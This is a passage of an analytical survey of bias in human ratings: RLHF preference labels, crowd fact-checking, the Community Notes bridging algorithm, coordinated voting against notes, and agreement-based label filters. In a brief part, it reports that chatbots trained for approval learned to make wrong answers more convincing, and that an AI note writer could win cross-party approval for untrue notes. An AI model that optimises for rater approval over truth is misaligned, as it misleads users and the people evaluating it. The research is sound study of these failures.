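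The human percentages are rough. The figure for length matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. The raters also agreed little about length. The study counts a unanimous choice as 100% agreement and a two-to-one split as 67%, so three people tossing coins would average 75%, or somewhat less if some votes were for a tie. The raters averaged 71.9% for length, 74.1% for agreement with the user and 80.7% for lists. If each person independently chose the padded version 39% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 34% of the time, so even the dislike of padding may be fairly mild in individuals.

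Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to find the source of the models' preferences. When only one response used a list, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time, although people clearly rejected jargon in the experiment. In ordinary responses, technical terms often come with real expertise, and the final choice alone doesn't show a reward model which of the two led to it. The raters may have judged each pair well and still produced data that wrongly train reward models to favor jargon.

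This comparison doesn't clearly show how much raters and models each contribute to the errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the training labels as human choices, but *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels in this collection, Skywork, as a hybrid. The people in the experiment also weren't the ones who had labelled the training data.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for padded responses fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. Performance on a general benchmark dropped by less than one percentage point. Although the retrained models chose padded responses at nearly the human rate, their choices on individual length pairs differed from people's almost as often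 as before.

The experiment answers the objection about length only for words that add nothing. It can't show whether raters give too much credit to longer answers that contain more information. It does show that people like the layout of lists, and choosing the more readable of two responses with the same content isn't an error. Preferring lists would be an error if a tidy layout led raters to overlook false statements, which the study didn't test. The evidence on confident tone is stronger in this respect because Hosking and colleagues checked the facts.

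### Familiar wording

Raters may also favour wording that sounds familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model, a language model that hasn't yet had training such as RLHF, assigns to a response. The reward for a response is then

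r = u + α log p,

where u is its real usefulness, p is its probability under the base model, and α is the extra credit for familiar text. (The full equation has a noise term as well.)

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. Two base models gave α values of 0.57 and 0.65. With each standard deviation of extra familiarity, the odds that raters considered a response more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

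When two responses are matched on correctness, the more familiar one may still be clearer or more complete, so some of this effect could be a reasonable preference. The pattern was weaker in a set of human choices between summaries. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models gave the preferred summary a higher probability in 52% to 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Typicality bias could make chatbots repetitive. RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

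p^γ × exp(u/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the base model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the trained model tells the first joke 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider this a major cause of mode collapse, in which a chatbot keeps giving nearly the same answer.

But the estimated α can't be used directly in this formula, because it comes from the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the corresponding α is about 0.0057, which gives a γ of only 1.06 and raises the first joke's share from 60% to 61%. The bias may well exist, but these estimates don't show that it is strong enough to cause mode collapse by itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding about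 raters but reports that output can also be too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

Even if raters cause some of the repetition, they haven't necessarily made a mistake. A rater who prefers the familiar joke may be giving an honest opinion about that pair. The problem arises when a chatbot then tells everyone the same joke, because no rater was asked to judge that repetition.

### Strain and working conditions

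Raters' preferences may also change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress or distressing material makes raters favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Because raters who work for the same vendor often share schedules, policies and content, many of them could shift in the same direction. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no rater data.

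Its calculation shows how a small shift in raters' choices could greatly change a chatbot's behavior. Suppose that strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two responses. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, they choose that response 53% of the time, which raises its score by about 0.12 relative to the other response under the Bradley-Terry formula. If training optimizes this score perfectly, with a penalty weight of 0.1 for departing from the original model, the chatbot's odds of giving the comforting response over the other more than triple.

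The 20% and the 15 points are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and nobody has shown that this strain affects preference labels. Raters might also favour comforting responses to distressed users because they think such responses are kinder, in which case the preference would be a considered judgment.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional support. Testing this requires records of individual raters' work, which companies keep private. Outsiders can test whether chatbots become more supportive on prompts about grief or loneliness than on neutral ones, but a company could also have trained for that deliberately.

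The planned pilot would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work by comparing three versions of one publicly available model, from successive stages of training, on 200 prompts. It can't show how strain affects raters, because GPT-4o, not people, rated the new response pairs used to train that model by preference. To test for a causal effect, the paper suggests controlled studies that compare people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the material could cause further harm.

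## Partisan errors in crowd fact-checking and aggregation across political divides

Politics can split a crowd into two camps that err in opposite directions, whereas raters who reward confident wording all err in the same direction. If a half-true story flatters one party, that party's supporters may overrate the story's accuracy and its opponents may underrate it. The roles may be reversed for the next story. Raters then share errors with their own side but not with the whole crowd.

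Suppose raters score an article whose true accuracy is t. Those on the left are off by g_L on average and those on the right by g_R. If a share q of the raters are on the left, the crowd's average approaches

t + q × g_L + (1 − q) × g_R.

Suppose left-wing raters are off by g_L = 0.8 points on average and right-wing raters by g_R = −0.8. A crowd that is 70% left-wing is then off by 0.32 points, and an evenly split crowd is exactly right. But if g_R is −0.2, the evenly split crowd is off by 0.3 points. This error, (g_L + g_R)/2, is the balanced crowd's shared offset b, which averaging can't remove.

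### Small balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether politically balanced crowds could do the work of fact-checkers. They used 207 articles from a set supplied by Facebook, whose software had favoured stories that were widely shared, possibly misleading, or about health or civic matters. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening, though half also saw the publisher's name. The researchers then drew balanced crowds of different sizes from these workers.

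The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. Among workers who saw the publisher, the average of eight ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average of 22 ratings correlated at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals.

This comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as well as they agree with each other would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. Still, the workers spent about 36 seconds on each article and did no research.

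A crowd of 26 people who knew the publishers rated the true article higher in 86% of pairs containing one true article and one that wasn't true. Crowds did better on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous (90% to 92%) than on the others (74% to 78%). All three fact-checkers chose the same verdict from "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell" for only 49% of articles, and their discussions during training showed that they had reasons for disagreeing. Some of the crowds' departures from the fact-checkers' majority verdict are therefore differences of judgment, not errors.

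Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on articles that weren't about politics, so the liberal bias that many Republicans suspect in fact-checkers may not fully explain the gap. Yet a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a politically balanced crowd of the same size. If Republicans had shared a large error that Democrats didn't offset, leaving Republicans out should have helped more. The study doesn't measure how skewed each party's ratings were on each story, so it can't show whether opposite errors cancelled or were small.

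Political balance is easier to achieve in the United States, where the two parties have similar numbers of supporters. Allen and colleagues warn that in other settings a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority group.

### Popular stories from unreliable sites

William Godel and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). Each day, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sites, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. Professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The researchers used 135 articles and treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct.

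A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Randomly drawn crowds and politically balanced crowds both stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine learning methods for combining the answers reached 68% on a set of articles where the benchmark for one fact-checker was 69.4%.

Balancing the crowd didn't close the gap, which suggests that opposite partisan errors weren't the main problem. False stories are often written to be believed, and a convincing one may deceive people on both sides. The articles in Godel and colleagues' study were also new, so participants could seldom find an existing fact-check, whereas many of the articles in Allen and colleagues' study were months or years old. Godel and colleagues also point out that their participants read whole articles and that all of the articles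 came from unreliable sites. Each of these differences could have affected the crowd's performance, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Who rates whom on Birdwatch

In both experiments, the researchers decided who rated what. Twitter (now X) left that choice to its users when it launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in January 2021. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful.

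According to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a 2022 study by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that contributors tend to rate content written from the opposing political perspective rather than their own side's. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites the same study as finding that contributors disproportionately flag posts they disagree with.

A note that corrects a political opponent may be accurate, so checking one's opponents isn't itself an error. But it means that a note's raters aren't a balanced sample, and a simple count of their votes partly reflects which side chose to rate the note. Birdwatch initially recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which a like-minded group could achieve without persuading anyone else.

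### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the 84% rule with bridging-based aggregation, which rewards approval from raters who usually disagree with one another. Their model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. μ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and i_u is higher for lenient raters. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note's term, i_n, is the approval that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

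Nobody tells the model what the notes are about or how the raters vote. It estimates all the terms together from the ratings, by adjusting them step by step to minimise

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σi_u² + Σi_n²) + 0.03 × (Σf_u² + Σf_n²).

The first sum covers every rating. If one group keeps approving notes that another rejects, the model can predict both groups' ratings well by giving them factors with opposite signs. The other two parts penalise large values, which keeps the model from overfitting to a few ratings. The penalty is five times as high for i_n as for the viewpoint factors, so the model explains approval by a shared viewpoint where it can.

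A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear under the post for everyone. A score of −0.08 or lower marks it as not helpful, and anything in between marks it as needing more ratings. In the 2022 version, the program fitted the model once and gave every note a provisional status. It then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched these statuses less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly, and fitted the model again. These filters removed about half the raters.

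X has kept this core. According to Laprevotte, it now covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits it every hour. A note must also have a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and meet several other conditions. Its status can change for two weeks after it is written.

### A partisan note against a broadly liked one

Suppose 80% of left-wing raters and 20% of right-wing raters find one note helpful, while 60% of each group find a second note helpful. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint factor of 1 and right-wing raters have −1, all raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.15. Because contributors choose what to rate, 90% of each note's ratings come from the left.

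For the partisan note, the model has to satisfy two equations (leaving out the penalties for now):

0.15 + i_n + f_n = 0.80 and 0.15 + i_n − f_n = 0.20.

The solution is i_n = 0.35 and f_n = 0.30. The same calculation for the broadly liked note gives i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.

| | Partisan note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the left | 80% | 60% |
| Approval on the right | 20% | 60% |
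| Approval among all its raters | 74% | 60% |
| The note's own term, i_n | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Shown to everyone? | No | Yes |

A plain vote would favour the partisan note by 74% to 60%. The model ranks the broadly liked note higher because it gives the two sides equal influence, even though one side supplied nine times as many ratings.

The penalties lower both scores, especially when ratings are few. With the effective penalty strength that Laprevotte calculates for the current system, and with the raters' factors held fixed, the notes score about 0.34 and 0.44 after 1,000 ratings. After 100 ratings they score 0.29 and 0.36, so neither appears. If those 100 ratings had come equally from both sides, the broadly liked note would have scored 0.41 and passed. A lopsided set of raters therefore delays a good note but doesn't by itself decide whether it eventually appears.

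### When both sides are wrong, or only one

The viewpoint product can absorb only differences between raters. If every rater finds a note more helpful than it deserves by the same amount b, the model adds b to i_n. Suppose a note repeats a false claim that people across the political spectrum believe, and 85% of raters on each side approve of it. With the numbers above, its i_n is 0.70, well above the threshold. If an accurate note contradicts the belief and only 30% on each side approve, its i_n is 0.15 and it stays hidden. In both cases raters agree across the divide, and the method uses that agreement to judge whether a note is helpful.

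The model also cannot detect when one side is right. The partisan note in the example may be accurate, and raters on the right may have rejected it because it corrects a popular right-wing claim. It would get the same score if it were propaganda. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some agreement between the parties and could miss good notes on contentious subjects, although they report that Birdwatch did produce good notes on politics and health. They also say that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy.

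Finding errors common to both sides requires evidence from outside the ratings. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Such errors seem to be rare in notes on that subject, but checking existing notes can't identify misleading posts that never received a note.

### What the notes do to readers

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who weren't Birdwatch contributors, showing some a misleading post by itself and others the same post with a note. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. But the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so luck may have inflated the bridging model's result. In a new survey in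 April 2022, with 46 different notes, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The bridging model raised the share of people who found the chosen notes helpful by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans, compared with simpler ways of choosing notes. A partisan gap remained in the later survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful. Some of the Republicans who didn't may have doubted accurate notes, while others may have disliked the notes' tone or choice of subject, which wouldn't be an error.

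The result also depends on what people are asked. Notes changed whether people agreed with a post's specific claim but had no clear effect on whether they rated the post as accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people accept that the claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

When Twitter showed notes to randomly chosen users during normal use, those users were also 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. Later studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced resharing by 45% to 62%. But about 80% of a post's engagement typically happens before the note appears, so the effect on the total spread of a misleading post is much smaller.

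### Notes that never appear

From January 2021 to January 2025, X published 8.3% of proposed Community Notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to a count cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This figure doesn't measure error, since many unpublished notes are presumably poor. But the paper also cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it, which suggests that many corrections are missed.

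Laprevotte traces much of the problem to the penalty on i_n, which has the same effect as giving every new note about nine imaginary ratings with no sign of helpfulness. If the real ratings exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict by r̄ on average, a note with k ratings passes only when

r̄ ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

r̄ must be at least 0.44 for a note with 100 ratings and at least 0.76 for a note with ten, which requires almost unanimous approval. This protects readers from notes that a few enthusiasts like, but it also withholds notes that few people have rated.

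Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that met every core condition except the minimum i_n. About a third (33.7%) would pass if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. But among notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no rating from a qualified rater after their first day.

A favourable rating can lower the average of a note that has just passed to below the threshold. This can happen when the rater is lenient and the rating exceeds the model's expected rating by less than 0.40.

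Truong and colleagues measured the errors directly by running X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the code withheld 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. With a realistic number and distribution of ratings, it withheld more than 40% in every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

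These percentages depend on the simulated notes. The chosen distribution of helpfulness puts more than a third of them over the threshold, and nobody knows the corresponding share on X. The same caution applies to the finding that almost 80% of published notes didn't deserve publication when notes were highly polarised. The simulation counted a note as undeserving if its true viewpoint was too far to one side, whether or not its content was accurate. Comparing full with sparse ratings is more informative, because it shows that the method can work well but is much less effective when ratings are scarce.

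### Organised voting

Raters can also give wrong ratings on purpose. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the system broke down completely when about 12% of raters marked down every note that deserved publication. The filter for unreliable raters caught most of them until they reached that share, when they shifted the consensus it uses to judge reliability and so escaped it. Raters who targeted notes with one political leaning could suppress them by making up between 5% and 20% of the crowd.

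Some accounts have also tried to organize votes against notes in practice. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that corrected a claim by an account called Shadow of Ezra about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. This case alone doesn't prove that the appeal worked, because notes also lose their status without any campaign. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

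People can also exploit a bridging system by faking a political identity. An account can rate other notes as a typical member of the opposing camp would, until the model assigns it that camp's viewpoint factor. Its approval of a partisan note then looks like support from across the divide. Laprevotte cites research showing that strategically positioned accounts can manipulate the algorithm this way.

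X has added defences that the basic model lacks. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists a search for cliques of accounts that rate together, a model that predicts changes in a note's status, and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings. The waiting period also delays notes further.

### One scale for every disagreement

The model gives each rater only one viewpoint factor. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it barely improved predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the production model still uses one. For their own analysis of who rates alike, the researchers gave each rater 200 factors. The similarities between pairs of raters formed two distinct clusters, as one would expect if most people belong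 to one of two camps.

Even if politics is the main division among raters, they may disagree about some notes for other reasons. Suppose that a note promotes an alternative treatment, and that 85% of the treatment's believers approve of it, compared with 15% of other people. Believers are equally common on the left and the right, but they supply 80% of the ratings because they are more interested in the subject. Approval is then 71% on both political sides. With μ at 0.15 and no penalties, i_n is 0.56 and the note appears. Adding a second factor for belief in the treatment would reduce i_n to 0.35, and the note would stay hidden. Correlations that remain among the ratings after accounting for the first factor could reveal such a group.

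A single scale may also suit some countries better than others. Twitter ran its tests in the United States, and Wojcik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results apply elsewhere.

### Newer versions and AI-written notes

Meta began testing its own Community Notes, based on X's algorithm, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and TikTok introduced a similar feature called Footnotes. By that summer, Meta had about 15,000 notes from 70,000 contributors, and TikTok had more than 80,000 contributors, according to Truong and colleagues. Neither company gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. Meta has reported publishing about 6% of proposed notes.

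Meta's design also affects which notes get enough ratings. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors see a feed of notes to rate, and notes that others already consider helpful may appear more prominently. That speeds up publication, but if early raters wrongly judge a note helpful, it could also get more attention from later raters. In Eickhoff's experiments, showing workers earlier votes reduced their accuracy. Meta's feed may have a weaker effect, because a note's position in a list is a less direct signal than a vote count.

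In its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content policies, what should lead the company to exclude a country from an international launch. Laprevotte reports a later conclusion that Community Notes was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

According to a public comment sent to the Oversight Board (2025), X responded to similar complaints about speed by announcing a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025. Laprevotte describes an additional model, in use since late 2025, that allows X to publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them. By Laprevotte's count, X publishes about 9% of notes, close to the earlier figure.

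Since July 2025, X has also let people connect AI systems that write notes, which human contributors rate like any others. The added notes could worsen the existing shortage of ratings by giving the same raters more to rate. Developers who train these systems to win approval may also encounter the problem Wen and colleagues found with chatbots, which learned to make wrong answers more convincing. An AI note writer that learned to appeal to both parties would pass the bridging test whether or not its notes were true.

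Other proposals change how the ratings count. The standard model gives equal weight to every rater who passes the filters, and *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) adds an estimate of each rater's quality. Laprevotte keeps the estimates of raters' leniency and viewpoint but replaces the threshold for notes. The new rule counts support and opposition separately for each camp. It publishes a note if the note's evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of a set number of notes that X has already published, and if the note would still qualify after one additional strongly negative rating.

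Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did, and added 35,945 others. A sample of raters from the wider contributor population found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X had published. Sampling reduces the problem of self-selection, but the raters judged helpfulness, and nobody checked the added notes against independent evidence. Because the rule uses X's past decisions as its standard, it would also publish a false note if both camps supported it as strongly as they had supported notes that X published earlier.

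## How quality checks based on agreement strengthen the majority's errors

Community Notes drops raters whose early ratings too often differ from the provisional results. Many labelling projects use similar checks because careless raters tend to disagree with everyone else. But a careful rater who avoids a mistake that most of the crowd makes also disagrees with the majority, so these checks can remove labels that would have corrected a shared error.

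### Removing raters who disagree

Suppose that a project collects labels for harmless posts in a dialect that 60% of its raters misread. These misreaders wrongly call nine posts in ten offensive. The other 40% know the dialect and get nine in ten right. (The experiments on dialect and toxicity found much smaller differences.) A randomly chosen rater is wrong

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

of the time, and a majority of three is wrong about 62% of the time.

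The project now scores raters by how often they match another randomly chosen rater. Misreaders match 56% of the time and dialect readers 44%. Someone who clicks at random matches 50% of the time, so a filter on this score would remove the dialect readers before the random clicker. Removing the dialect readers raises agreement between two raters from 51% to 82%, but a majority of three is then wrong 97% of the time.

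The same filter is useful when the outliers really are careless. Suppose that 80% of raters label 90% of posts correctly and the other 20% click at random. Removing the random raters cuts the error rate of a majority of three from 9% to 3%, and agreement rises from 70% to 82%. A rise in agreement therefore doesn't show whether a filter removed spam or the only people who understood the posts.

The damage also depends on the share of posts in dialect. If that share is 10%, and every rater labels 90% of the other posts correctly, misreaders match another rater 79% of the time and dialect readers 78%. A rater who clicks at random still matches only 50% of the time, so a filter that removes only the lowest scorers works as intended.

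### What filters remove in practice

To measure what a filter removes, researchers need datasets that keep spammers' answers and identify the spammers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their requirements. In the first, described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators manually identified 19 of these raters as low-quality. The second was a survey that asked 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were spammers, about their work.

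Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three scores and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The first score was a rater's average kappa with the other raters. The second, CrowdTruth, combines a rater's agreement with other raters and with the combined label, and adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to the Dawid-Skene model. It treats each label as either the correct answer or spam, and estimates how often each rater spams.

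On the safety data, removing nobody classifies 85% of raters correctly, since most are genuine. Kappa and MACE beat that figure when they removed fewer than 10% of raters and did best at around 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. As the filters removed more people, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters, and the labels for each item usually became more uniform. Fleisig and colleagues therefore advise removing less than 5% of raters.

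The researchers also added artificial spammers to find out why the filters failed. All three scores worked well against spammers who answered at random, but mostly failed against those who always gave the most common answer. Such a spammer can agree with the crowd more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. In the real data, most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who could be recognised gave unusually repetitive answers.

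Both datasets collected opinions or safety judgments, so the study shows that filters remove legitimate differences of judgment, not that they make factual errors worse. The spammer labels came from earlier manual checks, so they may contain mistakes.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) examined how removing raters with low CrowdTruth scores affects comparisons between political and gender groups. After this filtering, seven results about agreement within and between groups became significant, and seven others were no longer significant. Filtering can thus change which groups seem to agree, though here it didn't shift the results consistently in one direction.

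The majority label also represents some groups better than others, so a filter based on agreement with the majority puts some groups' raters at more risk of removal. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* measured how well 1,481 sentiment raters agreed with the majority labels for the texts they had rated. More than 450 had a kappa below 0.3. White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation weren't significant.

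The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.26. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a filter that required a kappa of at least 0.2 would remove about 20% of White raters and 26% of Black raters. The comparison doesn't show who was right about any text. It also understates disagreement, because each text had only about four labels and each rater's own label counted towards the majority.

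A majority of labels may not represent the people who took part. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that projects often set no limit on how many items one person can label. A filter may then judge everyone else by how closely they agree with a few prolific raters.

### Giving more weight to raters who seem reliable

A project can give dissenters' votes less weight instead of removing the dissenters. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes the usual assumption that most raters are reliable and that raters who often agree with the majority are more likely to be reliable. Neither part of this assumption holds for the dialect posts.

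Two rounds of Dawid-Skene estimation show the effect. Suppose that three misreaders and two dialect readers label a large set of dialect posts. To keep the arithmetic short, give each rater a single accuracy, assume that both labels are equally likely beforehand, and settle on the likelier label in each round. A rater with estimated accuracy a then has a vote with the weight

ln(a/(1 − a)),

which is negative when a is below one half.

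The procedure starts from the majority vote of all five raters, which is wrong 77.5% of the time. Measured against these labels, the misreaders appear 84% accurate and the dialect readers 32%, so their votes get weights of 1.69 and −0.76. The negative weight means that a dialect reader's vote counts as evidence for the opposite label.

| Step | Estimated accuracy of misreaders | Estimated accuracy of dialect readers | Wrong labels |
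|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | | | 77.5% |
| First round | 84% | 32% | 97.2% |
| Second round | 91% | 12% | 99.1% |

The estimates are almost exactly the reverse of the truth. More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because two explanations fit the votes equally well. Either three raters are 90% accurate and the other two are 10% accurate, or every true label is the opposite, in which case the three are 10% accurate and the two are 90% accurate.

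The algorithm improves the labels if most of them are correct at the start. With three dialect readers and two misreaders, the same steps raise the share of correct labels from 77.5% to 97.2% and then 99.1%. Independent answers for some of the dialect posts also help, because they show that the misreaders are only 10% accurate. Weighting the original five votes accordingly gives the correct label 99.1% of the time.

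Including other posts can stop the weights from reversing without correcting the error. If dialect posts are a tenth of the total and everyone is 90% accurate on the rest, the first-round accuracy estimates are 90% for the misreaders and 84% for the dialect readers. The resulting weights are too similar to change any label, so 77.5% of the dialect posts stay wrong.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this problem with 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority group that disagreed with the majority on divisive items. As the share of divisive items grew, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other methods still recovered the majority group's view but increasingly lost the minority's. MACE's estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.58 with the simulated values.

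Models that learn from each rater separately can reintroduce this problem. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns that weighting the raters in such a model to better predict the majority label could marginalise some views even more than majority voting does.

### Dropping items on which raters disagree

Some projects keep all their raters but discard items the raters disagree on. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), for instance, filters out recordings with low agreement to raise Krippendorff's alpha for the dataset. This may sensibly remove recordings that nobody could interpret.

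In the dialect example, suppose the project keeps only posts on which three randomly chosen raters are unanimous. That leaves 27% of the dialect posts, and 72% of the remaining labels on them are wrong, compared with 62% before. Of the posts that every rater gets right 90% of the time, 73% remain, and almost all their labels are correct. If dialect posts were originally a tenth of the data, the overall error rate falls from 9% to 3%. The filter makes the dataset more accurate overall but less accurate on dialect posts, which are now so scarce that a test of the whole dataset would probably miss the problem.

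Unanimous errors can also escape expert review. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three trained raters judged the logical quality of research reports, and agreement was a primary quality signal. An expert re-examined cases where the three gave different answers or their disagreement showed real ambiguity. This uses the expert's time well if mistakes produce disagreement, but a mistake that all three raters share doesn't trigger a review.

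The same selection can affect tests of aggregation methods. SQUARE, a collection of datasets for comparing these methods, includes SpamCF, the dataset that Burrell and Schoenebeck left out because it had answers only for unanimous items. Majority vote and most other methods will give the same labels for these items, so SpamCF is of little use for comparing them. If its creators accepted the answers because they were unanimous, the labels treated as correct would also include every unanimous mistake.

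*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers about labelling and argues that projects can achieve high agreement scores only by eliminating divergent raters or labels. This claim is too strong, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement. But a project that treats a high score as proof of quality has a reason to discard raters or labels that disagree with the majority.

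### Gold questions and bonuses that reward the common answer

Gold questions avoid these problems only if their answers don't come from rater agreement. If the project makes gold questions from the dialect posts on which raters agreed unanimously, 72% of the answers are wrong. Misreaders then score 68% and dialect readers 32%, so any pass mark between the two removes the dialect readers. If raters also see whether their answers were marked correct, newcomers learn the misreading.

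Paying raters for matching one another has a similar effect. Dialect readers who answer honestly match a random colleague 44% of the time. If one of them reverses every answer, the match rate rises to 56% and that rater's income from matching rises by about 29%. If all the dialect readers did this, every rater would be wrong 90% of the time and a majority vote of three raters would be wrong 97% of the time. Removing the dialect readers would produce the same error rates.

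Real raters may not know what the others will answer, but they can often guess what a client expects. Munir and colleagues describe research in which workers in the Global South, fearing they wouldn't be paid, suppressed their own views and tried to guess what the client wanted. Their review doesn't estimate how many labels this changes.

### Biased raters who pass other checks

Checks that catch inattention can also miss a shared bias. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju designed a task to measure whether raters' opinions affect their work. Raters follow written guidelines with examples to label statements on topics such as abortion as biased or neutral, and then give their own opinion on each topic. The guidelines concern a statement's wording, not its position, so raters make an error if they call a statement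 neutral just because they agree with it.

*Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, by Gemalmaz and Yin, describes a 2019 study in which raters were more likely to call a statement neutral when it matched their opinion. Making raters aware of their own bias reduced the effect.

Gemalmaz and Yin ran a similar test with 110 Mechanical Turk workers who had all passed an attention check. The workers sorted 12 statements about gun control into facts and opinions. Across all 12, the workers' politics did not correlate significantly with the direction of their mistakes. On the five hardest, mistakes tended to favour the worker's own side, with a weak but significant correlation of 0.22. The evidence is modest because there were few statements and the researchers tried several cut-offs for "hardest".

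They also built an aggregation model that allows for such bias. The probability that a rater calls a statement a fact is

exp(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz]),

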